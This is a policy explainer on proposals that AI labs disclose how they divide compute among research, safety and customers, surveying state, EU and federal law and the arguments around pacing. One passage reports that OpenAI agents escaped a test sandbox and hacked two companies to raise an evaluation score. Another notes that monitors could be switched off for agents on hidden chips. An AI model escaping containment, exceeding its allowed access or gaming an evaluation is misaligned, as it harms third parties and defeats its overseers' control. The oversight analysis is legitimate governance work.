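Labs must report on their internal use of models, but only on its risks. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A lab worried about automated research could include how much compute its agents use, but it doesn't have to, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

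A lab could also make a compute commitment legally binding by writing it into the safety framework that California requires large developers to publish and follow. A developer that breaks its framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). If OpenAI had written its 20 per cent pledge into such a framework, California might have been able to enforce it. The fine would be a weak deterrent, though. Anthropic's safety research used roughly $32 million of compute a week by the earlier estimate, so $1 million would pay for a little over five hours of it.

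New York's RAISE Act sets the same thresholds and requires the same transparency report. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

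To register, a developer files a disclosure statement. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the statement must give the company's names, its addresses, its main owners and three contacts, plus any other information required by DIGIT, the state office that runs the scheme. DIGIT may also consider further reporting or publication rules that would help safety and transparency.

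New York could therefore try to use a regulation, rather than a new statute, to require labs to report how they divide their compute. But the Act's examples of extra reporting, such as information after a safety incident, don't include compute. A lab could argue that a rule on its whole compute budget goes beyond what the legislature authorised.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep the documentation listed in its Annex XI, which includes the computational resources used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The European AI Office, which supervises these models, can ask to see this documentation, but developers don't have to publish it.

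Stricter safety duties begin at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. Using the same calculation as before, a run of that size costs about $22 million. The earlier hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters would use 9 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly too few to trigger these duties.

The EU counts more compute than California does, because Recital 111 of the Act includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, but the total still covers only one model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so little of a lab's experimental work would appear in the documentation.

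Most frontier labs have chosen to meet the Act's safety duties by following a Code of Practice. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed its safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show that it complies in other ways and may receive more requests for information. The European Commission has expected signatories to comply since August 2025 and was due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

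The Code is unusual in mentioning compute for safety work. Signatories must give the people who evaluate their models adequate compute, staff and engineering help, and enough time with the model before release. The Code recommends at least twenty working days. Independent evaluators should get the same support.

A lab meets this duty by showing that its evaluators had enough compute, regardless of their share of the total. This is in one respect a better test than a percentage, because the clearest sign of trouble at OpenAI's Superalignment team was that managers refused its requests for compute. But the duty covers only evaluation, so it would have done little to help that team's research.

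### What securities law adds

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish its accounts, first in a registration statement and then every quarter. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires it to report the cost of revenue on a separate line, and accounting standards require it to disclose its total spending on research and development. Readers can therefore distinguish a lab's spending on serving customers from its spending on research, but each figure combines compute with other costs, such as salaries.

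Anthropic's filing also gave its total expense for compute and infrastructure, which let Gan calculate an upper limit on paying customers' share. An accounting rule on business segments may help explain why Anthropic disclosed the total. It requires a listed company to disclose the significant expenses that its top decision-maker regularly sees for each segment, so what the company publishes depends partly on how its managers keep their own accounts. Anthropic says it assesses compute as a total, which is also how it reported the expense. The managers who allocate the compute presumably see more detailed figures, though perhaps in chips instead of dollars.

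The same rule might require a lab to publish its spending on safety compute if its chief executive regularly received that figure as a separate, significant expense. A lab that wanted to keep the figure secret would therefore have a reason not to prepare it for the chief executive.

Without such a figure, readers can't separate safety work from other research spending, even when the sums are large. If Anthropic's safety research used $32 million of compute a week throughout the third quarter of 2026, it cost roughly $400 million, compared with an operating loss of $567 million. The next change in American accounting standards won't make companies report this cost separately either. Starting with their annual reports for 2027, listed companies must break their main expense lines into categories such as employee pay and depreciation, but rented compute isn't a required category.

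Financial accounts are more reliable than a lab's voluntary figures, because auditors examine the annual statements and investors can sue over material errors. But the accounts cover fewer labs, since OpenAI is not yet publicly traded and Google and Meta don't report their AI labs' compute separately.

### The federal rule that was never finished

In 2024 the US government came close to collecting compute data regularly from every American frontier developer. Fist and colleagues report that in January the government gathered information privately from these companies under the Defense Production Act, which lets it demand information from industry for national defence. In September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report each quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The department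 never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

About 100,000 H100s reach that speed with 16-bit numbers. At 25 per cent utilisation, they would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 47 days. An official who knew the size of a lab's cluster and the number of operations in its run could have worked out that the run occupied the cluster for about half the quarter, but not whether the lab used the other half for experiments, customers or safety tests. The public would have learned even less, because the reports were to be confidential.

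### Pending bills and the White House

Published descriptions of the four main federal bills mention no requirement to report a full compute split. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three newest. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the original version on 23 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, hire independent auditors and report serious incidents. They would also send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, much as SB 53 requires in California. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a revised version by Representative Lori Trahan sets no binding federal safety standards.

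The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, deals more directly with automated research. It would require a company to report an internal model that had shown, without being prompted, that it could materially speed up or automate AI development. The government would know that such a model existed, but not how many chips the lab had given it.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. This would put officials in a strong position to ask questions, but each decision, like the existing thresholds, would apply to a single model.

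The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to requiring compute figures. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is probably the easiest input to count. CAISI could hardly enforce a compute limit without knowing how much each lab used for development, so the bill could lead labs to report that amount separately from the compute used to serve customers. Safety work would appear separately only if CAISI excluded it from "development" or asked for it as a category. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the new bills, but note that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

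New York legislators have proposed something similar in the RAISE Act 2.0, introduced at the end of October 2026. It would cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion on developing frontier models over three years. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that these companies would tell the state each quarter how much of their AI research is automated. The answer would depend heavily on what they measured. Anthropic counted tasks when it found that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development, and a lab could report that kind of figure without disclosing anything about its chips.

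The New York bill would also let DIGIT limit the compute that a developer uses for training and for automated research when this is necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. To set such a limit sensibly, the office would need to know how much compute already goes to each. Its figures could still leave out compute used to serve customers or do safety research, since the limit wouldn't apply to either unless the safety work itself involved training or automated research.

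None of these bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and New York's legislative session ends at the close of 2026, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that haven't passed by then.

OpenAI favours a federal law based on SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, which starts in 2027. A law that copied only the first two would not require labs to disclose how they divide their compute. But OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also proposes that developers share measurements of AI's contribution to its own development with CAISI. These could include the compute used by research agents if CAISI asked for it.

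The White House has been acting without new legislation. Its Accord on Super Intelligence dates from September 2026. Hashim and colleagues report that in the week to 4 December, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hiring an auditor does not require a lab to report how it divides its compute. An auditor assessing the risks of automated research would have good reason to ask how much compute the research agents use, but the lab might never have to publish the answer.

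## Why has reporting of the split been proposed, and what is said against it?

Most of the pressure on labs to report how they divide their compute has come from people in or close to the AI industry. Many of them think automated research may soon force governments to slow AI development, and that nobody could manage this without knowing how labs use their chips. Critics doubt the case for slowing down, or think the figures would help rivals, mislead the public or favour whichever lab designed them.

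### How the idea gained support in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

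A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs published an open letter, Pacing the Frontier. They wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wrote that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone (text reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They did not call for a slowdown yet, and they did not mention compute.

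OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. But only about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed it, along with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, according to a count that Mowshowitz quotes.

The Institute for Progress made the general request specific on 6 August. Fist and colleagues want labs to publish how much compute they use for pre-training, reinforcement learning, other post-training, research outside training, and commercial inference. They also want to know how much goes to experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people. But they want labs to report this voluntarily, writing that "we do not recommend legal mandates to disclose this information". They want Congress to require openness only about risk management, incidents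 and the documents that describe how a model should behave, and to protect whistleblowers.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the OpenAI incident could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. Under his plan, labs would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, then agree on limits with other companies in democratic countries. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. A few days later, Anthropic published its measurements of automation, oversight and compute allocation, saying the public needs more information as the world considers slowing down. It wants its embedded evaluators to monitor these figures.

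The most detailed proposals came in November from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the AI 2027 scenario. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed that labs regularly report their compute split and that independent auditors verify it. Dean and Larsen suggested a report every two weeks.

Other proposals go further. One would have labs publish their compute spending every day, with criminal penalties for executives who conceal it. AI 2040: Plan A, an earlier plan from the AI Futures Project for an agreement between the United States and China, would open nearly all frontier AI research to the public.

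| Proposal | What labs would report | Who would see it | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fist and colleagues | Compute by task, including each stage of training | Public | No |
| Anthropic | Compute allocation, automation and oversight | Public and outside evaluators | No, Anthropic published by choice |
| Lifland | Compute for AI research, safety and customers | Auditors, and ideally the public | Ideally with government support |
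| Dean and Larsen | Compute by use, every two weeks | Public and auditors | Eventually |
| Daily disclosure | Spending on training and inference | Public and auditors | Yes |
| AI 2040 | Nearly all research, including code | Public | Yes, under an international agreement |

### Early warning

A lab whose researchers suddenly become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. Tadepalli makes this point about Anthropic, and AI 2027 forecast a similar shift. If labs reported their split often, outsiders might notice the shift before the resulting model came out, and governments would have more time to respond.

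The existing accounts are published too late to show a shift in the split soon after it happens. Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 became public on 26 October, almost four months after the period ended. If the lab had moved a large share of its chips to research in January, outsiders could not have seen the change in those accounts for more than nine months. A report every two weeks could have shown it by February.

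Public tests of models can also miss an acceleration in AI progress. In August, Fist and colleagues noted that Anthropic's benchmarks suggested faster progress, while Epoch AI's independent ones showed no recent change in pace. METR later saw stronger evidence of acceleration at Anthropic, partly because it could see results from unreleased models. A compute report would have given outsiders another clue, though it would not have settled the disagreement.

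The warning would fail if automation did not change how a lab divided its chips. Agents that choose better experiments can speed up research without using more compute. A lab could also quadruple its fleet and keep the same percentages, which would give it four times as many chips for research. Reports would therefore need to give the total as well as the shares.

Reporting the split would give competitors, as well as governments, earlier warning. A lab that saw a rival move chips into research might do the same. Axios describes the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to keep going whatever the others do, even if all would prefer to slow down.

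Whether reporting would make the race worse depends partly on what labs already believe about each other. Suppose a lab uses 60 per cent of its compute for research. A rival that had guessed 75 per cent could relax on seeing the true figure, but one that had guessed 45 per cent might decide it had fallen behind. There is little public evidence on which mistake is more common. Labs compete for the same staff and suppliers, so they probably know more about each other than the public does. If so, reporting would teach the public more than it would teach the labs.

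Supporters of daily disclosure see this rivalry as an advantage, because competitors would watch each other closely and warn others when a lab's use of computing power jumped. But a competitor can give that warning and also speed up its own work. Daily figures would also show rivals when a large training run started and stopped, and many of the jumps would reflect only that. A two-week total would smooth out some of this noise and still arrive early enough for most purposes.

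### Holding labs to their promises

Promises of compute for safety are hard to enforce when outsiders can't measure how a company uses its compute. OpenAI, for example, pledged a fifth of its compute to safety, but the public learned only from anonymous sources that requests for compute from its safety team had been refused. Regular reports would have made it much easier to settle whether OpenAI kept its pledge, provided it had also said how much compute it had secured when it made the pledge.

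Reporting the split would also help readers interpret vaguer statements. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying AI's risks, addressing them and telling the public about them. The company's measurement, published a few days later, put safety at 6 per cent of research compute. The two statements are compatible, because effort includes people's time as well as chips, but readers can now ask Anthropic a more specific question: what fraction of its staff does this work?

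The same example shows how a crude number could mislead. If Anthropic raised its share from 6 to 12 per cent, many people would probably conclude that its models had become safer, although the extra chips might have gone to large experiments from which researchers learned little. A lab could also raise its share by relabelling existing projects. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the boundary of capability research too fuzzy for a perfect measure, and would rather count some harmless work as capability research than leave some capability research out.

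Dean and Larsen accept that labs would try to improve their figures without improving their conduct. Part of their answer is to have each report describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the lab had classified as something other than capability research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. This would make it riskier to pass off capability research as something else, but it would not show whether the safety work was any good. Reports would therefore be more useful for checking promises about resources than for judging how dangerous a lab's models are.

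### Evidence for policy and for investors

Governments are considering limits on compute for training and automated research without knowing how much labs use for either. In a statement that Mowshowitz reprints, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI argued that the public and policymakers cannot make democratic decisions about the pace of AI without the necessary information. He wanted stronger transparency in the United States first, covering frontier training, internal deployment and the pace of progress.

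Better figures could support a decision against regulation as easily as one in favour. If labs reported that AI-led research used only a few per cent of their compute and that the amount was growing slowly, a strict limit would be harder to justify. This argument therefore depends less than the others on views about pacing.

Investors also have reasons to want more detail. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) argue that gaps in Anthropic's share-sale filing make the market more opaque and increase financial risk. More than 40 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell it computing power. Anthropic has not disclosed how much it pays each company or how much income it receives through each. Strauss and O'Reilly want the Securities and Exchange Commission to request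 more information, partly because other labs will probably follow the precedent when they list their shares. They are mainly concerned with whether the business is sound, but an investor who wants to know if Anthropic can cut its spending would also care how much of its compute goes to research.

Labs usually object that such details are trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters report, Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protected confidential information. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show how much a lab with such control can remove.

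How much a rival could learn depends on how detailed the reports are. A competitor could not work out how to build a better model from knowing that a lab spends 70 per cent of its compute on research, and investors can already estimate rough limits on Anthropic's share from its accounts. But if a lab's reports showed reinforcement learning rising from 20 to 45 per cent of its research compute in three months, competitors could reasonably guess that the lab had found a way to get more from that stage of training, and they might look for it themselves.

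Fist and colleagues ask for this kind of breakdown. They consider the commercial risk manageable because the leading American and Chinese labs probably understand the industry's general technical trends already. They concede that some details of new breakthroughs may be unsuitable for publication, but they think the public interest in disclosing what a particular company is doing to automate research outweighs the commercial harm. They also point out that labs used to be far more open. OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in 2020, and Google published detailed results on how to scale models in 2022.

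That precedent is weaker than it looks, because far less money depended on secrecy in 2020. Labs could compromise by publishing broad categories quickly and the computing power used at each stage of training a year later. The broad categories provide most of the early warning, so little of it would be lost, and rivals would get older information about training.

### Would reporting help China?

Some critics worry most about helping Chinese labs, either by revealing research or by preparing the way for a slowdown that China does not join. A report of the compute split would reveal much less than full research transparency. AI 2040 gives rough estimates of how much of the progress in algorithms would leak to secret projects under different systems:

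| System considered in AI 2040 | Who can see the research | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | The public, except for model parameters and some data | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Auditors on site, who send out redacted reports | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Auditors and researchers who may not leave or send information out | About 14% |
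| Ban on large-scale AI research | Inspectors who check that no such research takes place | No new algorithms to leak |

AI 2040 still recommends total transparency. Under the plan, the United States and China would already be limiting new algorithms, and the planners worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Outside experts could check labs' safety claims, and many more researchers could work on safety. Openness would also weaken the incentive to race, since a lab that discovered a better algorithm would immediately share it with its competitors. Publishing only the compute split would not have this effect, because each lab would keep its discoveries secret.

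The estimates are guesses, but they show that the objection about China applies far more strongly to publishing research than to reporting a few percentages. Learning that Anthropic uses 6 per cent of its research compute for safety would not help a Chinese lab match Anthropic's models.

A more serious worry is a slowdown that binds only American labs. Fist and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, warn that rules without an international agreement could put US companies at a disadvantage, particularly against Chinese ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that pacing American labs would slow Chinese labs too. Chinese companies train on the output of American models and may steal models or algorithms, so they would have less to copy. This is plausible for labs that follow closely, but less so as they develop more of their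 own methods. In any case, the worry is an objection to acting on the reports, since American labs could publish their compute split for years without slowing down.

### A condition for any agreement to slow down

Lifland argues that almost any agreement to pace AI would depend on checking how labs use compute, even if its rules did not mention compute. A lab could otherwise break the agreement by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody was watching. Auditors would therefore need to account for every chip and know the purpose of each job.

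A rule might make labs wait three months before using a new model for their own research. To enforce it, auditors would have to check that no internal job ran the new model, distinguish internal jobs from customers' jobs, and make sure the lab did not pose as a customer. The lab might also use another company's model instead. A rule requiring labs to monitor research agents would also be hard to enforce, because a lab could switch off the monitor for agents running on hidden chips.

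Lifland also opposes agreements that only delay large training runs. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms during the delay, creating what Lifland calls a software overhang. If better algorithms doubled the value of each operation every six months, a lab that waited a year would get four times as much from the same chips. The delayed model would then bring a larger jump in ability. To prevent this, an agreement would also have to limit compute for experiments, and auditors would have to know how much labs used for them.

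The argument is persuasive for agreements with strict rules, though Lifland expresses only medium confidence in it. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. But an agreement requires reports to auditors, and Lifland accepts that publishing them is less necessary. Someone who supports pacing and takes trade secrets seriously could therefore favour confidential reports, so the case for publication must rest mainly on the other arguments.

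The argument also depends on pacing being worthwhile. Fist and colleagues are unsure that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, which could include slower economic growth and later cures for diseases. They call "pacing" a vague term and worry that governments would implement it badly. In their version, labs would move compute from the most dangerous research to safety work, customers and new applications, but only if automated research crossed a threshold of severe risk. Somebody would have to see where the compute went, so even these cautious supporters would then need something like a reported split.

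In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticises the letter Pacing the Frontier for playing down the danger. He says that ordinary security measures and oversight will be useless against AI that improves itself. On that view, a compute report would at best record that a disaster was approaching. It could still help people enforce the kind of halt his position implies.

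In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. An agreement among companies to slow down also has legal problems. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, mentioned antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Amodei wrote in his first essay that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

### Who designs the measure?

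Karpf, a critic of technology companies' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower race. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, makes a similar point about American labs, which are warning of risks just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models threaten their business. Amodei acknowledges a tension in trying to improve safety by leading the industry, since being ahead also speeds up everyone else. He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

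A lab can design a measure that suits it without having bad motives. Z.ai spent 95 per cent of its compute budget on research in the first half of 2025, mostly because it had few customers. Anthropic spent at least 73 per cent on uses other than serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. A ranking by research share would make Z.ai look more aggressive, although Anthropic spent about 35 times as much on those uses. A ranking by dollars would reverse the order. Established labs with many customers therefore have an interest in reporting shares rather than totals, and newcomers have the opposite interest.

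Anthropic's own measure does not obviously make the company look better, since it leaves out safety work that also makes models more capable. Still, there are few independent alternatives. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, published in February 2025, lists only two open sets of guidelines, one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and one in draft guidelines on general-purpose AI. Whoever runs a reporting scheme would do better to publish both shares and totals, and to let people without a stake in any lab write the definitions.

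### Should reporting be compulsory?

The Institute for Progress opposes a mandate, which fits its general criteria for policy. Fist and colleagues want measures that have few downsides if the risks turn out to be small, and that avoid creating a regulator that could be misused. A law would also have to define each category before labs had much experience of measuring them, and Anthropic describes its own measurements as prototypes.

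But voluntary reporting conflicts with another of their criteria, that policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. Anthropic published its safety share and attracted headlines about how low it was. Labs that published nothing avoided that criticism, even if their shares were lower. Fist and colleagues hope that employees and the Frontier Model Forum will persuade labs to be more open. The response to Pacing the Frontier suggests that employees have some influence, but they seem less likely to persuade a lab to publish a figure that would embarrass it.

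Amodei has moved towards legislation but has not asked for a law requiring compute reporting. His November essay proposes five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing. Embedded evaluators could still examine the compute figures, and a speed limit might require them.

Dean and Larsen propose that a lab first include its reports in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, then move them into its financial disclosures or publish them under a regulation, where the penalties would be stronger. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully when they could be liable for mistakes, but accept that executives might still lie or be deceived by their staff.

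## What would a reported split reveal, and what would it hide?

A reported split would show how a lab divides its computing power and, if the lab reported it often, when its priorities changed. It would not show how capable the lab's models had become or whether its safety work was any good. Even an honest report could mislead, because the same use of computing power gives very different percentages depending on what the lab counts as research.

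### One lab, four research shares

A hypothetical lab uses 100 units of compute in a year, measured in chip time:

| Use | Units |
|---|---|
| Paying customers | 30 |
| Free users | 12 |
| Staff use of models | 8 |
| Experiments and data generation | 35 |
| Final training runs | 9 |
| Safety research | 6 |

Experiments, data generation and final training add up to 44 units, so the lab could report that research takes 44 per cent of its compute. Including safety research raises the figure to 50 per cent. The lab could also include staff use, since many of its staff are researchers, which would raise the figure to 58 per cent. An outsider who knew only the share of compute used to serve paying customers might count everything else as research, even serving free users, and arrive at 70 per cent.

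Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that most of the company's compute went to research and development. Paying customers use less than a third of the compute at both Anthropic and the hypothetical lab, but research takes "most" of the hypothetical lab's compute only if the definition of research includes staff use.

The hypothetical lab's safety share also depends on the denominator. Safety research takes 6 per cent of its total compute but 12 per cent of its research compute, if safety counts as research. Anthropic's published 6 per cent is a share of research compute, so it should be compared with the hypothetical lab's 12 per cent.

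Staff use is especially hard to classify. The 8 units might include a researcher's coding agent running experiments all night and a lawyer's summary of a contract. If research agents account for 5 of the 8 units, research, including safety, takes 55 per cent of the total.

Serving customers can also help research, because labs may train new models on the conversations. In Dean and Larsen's invented example of a report, the lab uses 19 per cent of its compute for ordinary serving of customers and another 2 per cent for customer conversations that feed into training. They add the 2 per cent to the 64 per cent for capability research, making 66 per cent.

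### Compute, capital and headcount

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and what effects this has. Three concern resources: the distribution of compute, the capital share of research spending, and the number of researchers. None of the 14 tracks automation perfectly, so the paper recommends using several together.

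To measure the distribution of compute, a lab counts the operations it uses for each stage of training, for evaluation, for experiments, for internal inference and for serving outsiders. Dividing by the total gives each share:

share of an activity = compute used for the activity ÷ total compute × 100

Labs probably have most of the data already, because they track compute closely to control costs and plan ahead, but sorting the data is harder. Chan and colleagues suggest using one automatic classifier to label the jobs sent to a computing cluster and another to label the logs of agents and chats.

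A shift towards internal inference could mean that AI is doing more of the research. Comparing internal with external inference helps rule out ordinary growth, since a growing company uses more of both. The hypothetical lab uses 8 units for its staff and 42 for outsiders, a ratio of 0.19. The ratio stays the same if both amounts double, but rises to 0.38 if only internal inference doubles.

The ratio can still mislead. It would rise if the lab lost customers, and it could fall even as automation advanced. If the lab made its internal models four times as efficient, its agents could do twice as much work with 4 units as they used to do with 8. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that both market conditions and efficiency gains can change the distribution.

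The capital share measures how much of a lab's research budget goes to compute instead of people:

capital share = research compute cost ÷ total research spending × 100

If each unit of compute costs $100 million, the hypothetical lab's 50 units of research and safety compute cost $5 billion. Salaries and other research costs add $1.25 billion, so compute accounts for 80 per cent of the $6.25 billion total. A lab could calculate this capital share from its existing accounts.

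The capital share should rise as AI takes over work that people used to do. But Chan and colleagues note that it also rises when a lab trains larger models, pays more for chips or wastes compute. If chip prices rose by 30 per cent, roughly as rental prices did in 2026, the hypothetical lab's capital share would rise from 80 to 84 per cent. Cutting salaries and other costs by a fifth would raise it only to 83 per cent. A rising capital share is therefore weak evidence of automation unless the lab also reports its chip prices and the size of its training runs.

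The headcount measure counts AI researchers by team and seniority. It excludes business and legal staff and people who build products on top of existing models. Chan and colleagues would also track how much researchers differ in performance, using rough indicators such as salaries, completed goals and the compute each person controls. Headcount is available from personnel records, but performance is much harder to compare between labs.

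A falling headcount could mean fewer people can do the same research with AI's help. It could also mean fewer people are left to check the AI's work. But a lab might also cut staff because it is short of money. Headcount could also rise as automation advances, because as long as some essential task still needs people, AI can make each person more valuable and give the lab a reason to hire more.

Headcount also helps readers interpret the compute split. Suppose the hypothetical lab has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom work on safety. Each safety researcher has 0.06 units of compute, slightly more than the 0.05 units each of the others has. The low safety share then reflects a small team more than a lack of chips. If 300 people worked on safety, each would have only 0.02 units, compared with about 0.06 for each of the others, and a shortage would be more likely.

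Chan and colleagues consider the compute distribution the most commercially sensitive of these three measures. They suggest that governments collect it confidentially, perhaps as a total for the whole industry. But an industry total would hide a sudden change at one lab. If five equally large labs each used 8 per cent of their compute internally and one doubled that share, the industry figure would rise only to 9.6 per cent.

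### What changes over time could show

In its second year, the hypothetical lab doubles its compute and changes how it divides it:

| Use | Year 1 units | Year 1 share | Year 2 units | Year 2 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | 30 | 30% | 50 | 25% |
| Free users | 12 | 12% | 20 | 10% |
| Staff use of models | 8 | 8% | 32 | 16% |
| Experiments and data generation | 35 | 35% | 76 | 38% |
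| Final training runs | 9 | 9% | 14 | 7% |
| Safety research | 6 | 6% | 8 | 4% |
| Total | 100 | 100% | 200 | 100% |

The safety share has fallen from 6 to 4 per cent, but safety researchers have 8 units of compute instead of 6, enough to run a third more experiments of the same size. Compute for experiments, data generation and final training has more than doubled, from 44 to 90 units. For each unit of safety research, the lab used about 7 units on this other work in the first year and about 11 in the second. If a critic said that the lab had cut its safety share by a third, the lab could reply that it had raised safety compute by a third.

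A fall in the share of compute that a lab spends on capability research does not prove that the lab is using less compute to advance AI, because its total compute may be growing. Dean and Larsen illustrate a deliberate slowdown with a lab that cuts capability research from 64 to 19 per cent of its compute. If that lab's total compute quadrupled over the same period, from 100 units to 400, its capability research would grow from 64 units to 76. Josh You finds that Anthropic's compute spending increases about fourfold a year.

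The second-year figures also show a shift from customers to internal use. Outside users have more compute than before, but their share has fallen from 42 to 35 per cent, while the share for staff use has doubled. The ratio of internal to external inference has risen from 0.19 to 0.46. Greater use of research agents is a likely explanation, but the lab's sales and legal staff might also have started using agents. A separate figure for research agents would show how much of the increase came from research.

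Repeated reports could also reveal a growing programme of unreleased models. Suppose that 25 of the 76 units the lab counts as experiments and data generation went to training one large model that it never released. If the report listed large training runs separately from small experiments, outsiders would see 25 units of large training runs that they couldn't match to any released model.

A reported split would not show whether a lab was holding back a powerful model or had abandoned a failed one. Figures on how much the lab's staff used unreleased models would help distinguish the two, since people are unlikely to run a failed model heavily for months. Labs could produce these figures if they recorded which model was used in every inference job, as Dean and Larsen propose.

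### What no split can show

A reported split would not show gains in efficiency. If the hypothetical lab adopted a training method that needed half as much compute, its 14 units of final training in the second year would achieve what used to take 28, but the split would be the same.

Chan and colleagues propose measuring such gains separately, as the yearly percentage reduction in the compute needed to reach a fixed test score. Measuring this properly may require training extra models with different amounts of compute. The measure also doesn't show the highest score a lab could reach, or whether the gain came from better algorithms, better data or larger training runs.

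Important discoveries can take very little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that developing the Transformer, the design most language models are based on, took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. One H100 chip at 25 per cent utilisation would finish that in under two days. FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one of the Transformer's main calculations, took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or a month on the same chip.

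Developing ZeRO, a method for spreading the training of large models over many chips, took a negligible number of operations but needed hardware capable of 50,000 trillion operations a second, equivalent to about 50 H100s. A report of operations or chip-hours would barely show this work.

Westover and Sheffield argue that how a lab classifies activities that use very little compute doesn't much matter. This is sensible for adding up shares, since a few small jobs barely change the total. But a small job can matter far more to progress than its share suggests. These examples are several years old, and researchers may need much larger experiments to find out whether a new idea works on today's models.

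Equal amounts of compute also don't produce equal gains in ability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that some kinds of training improve a model more than others for the same compute. Reasoning training uses methods such as reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through problems, and it probably had especially high returns at the time. The hypothetical lab could move 3 of its 9 units of final training from pre-training to reasoning training and get a stronger model without changing any line in its report.

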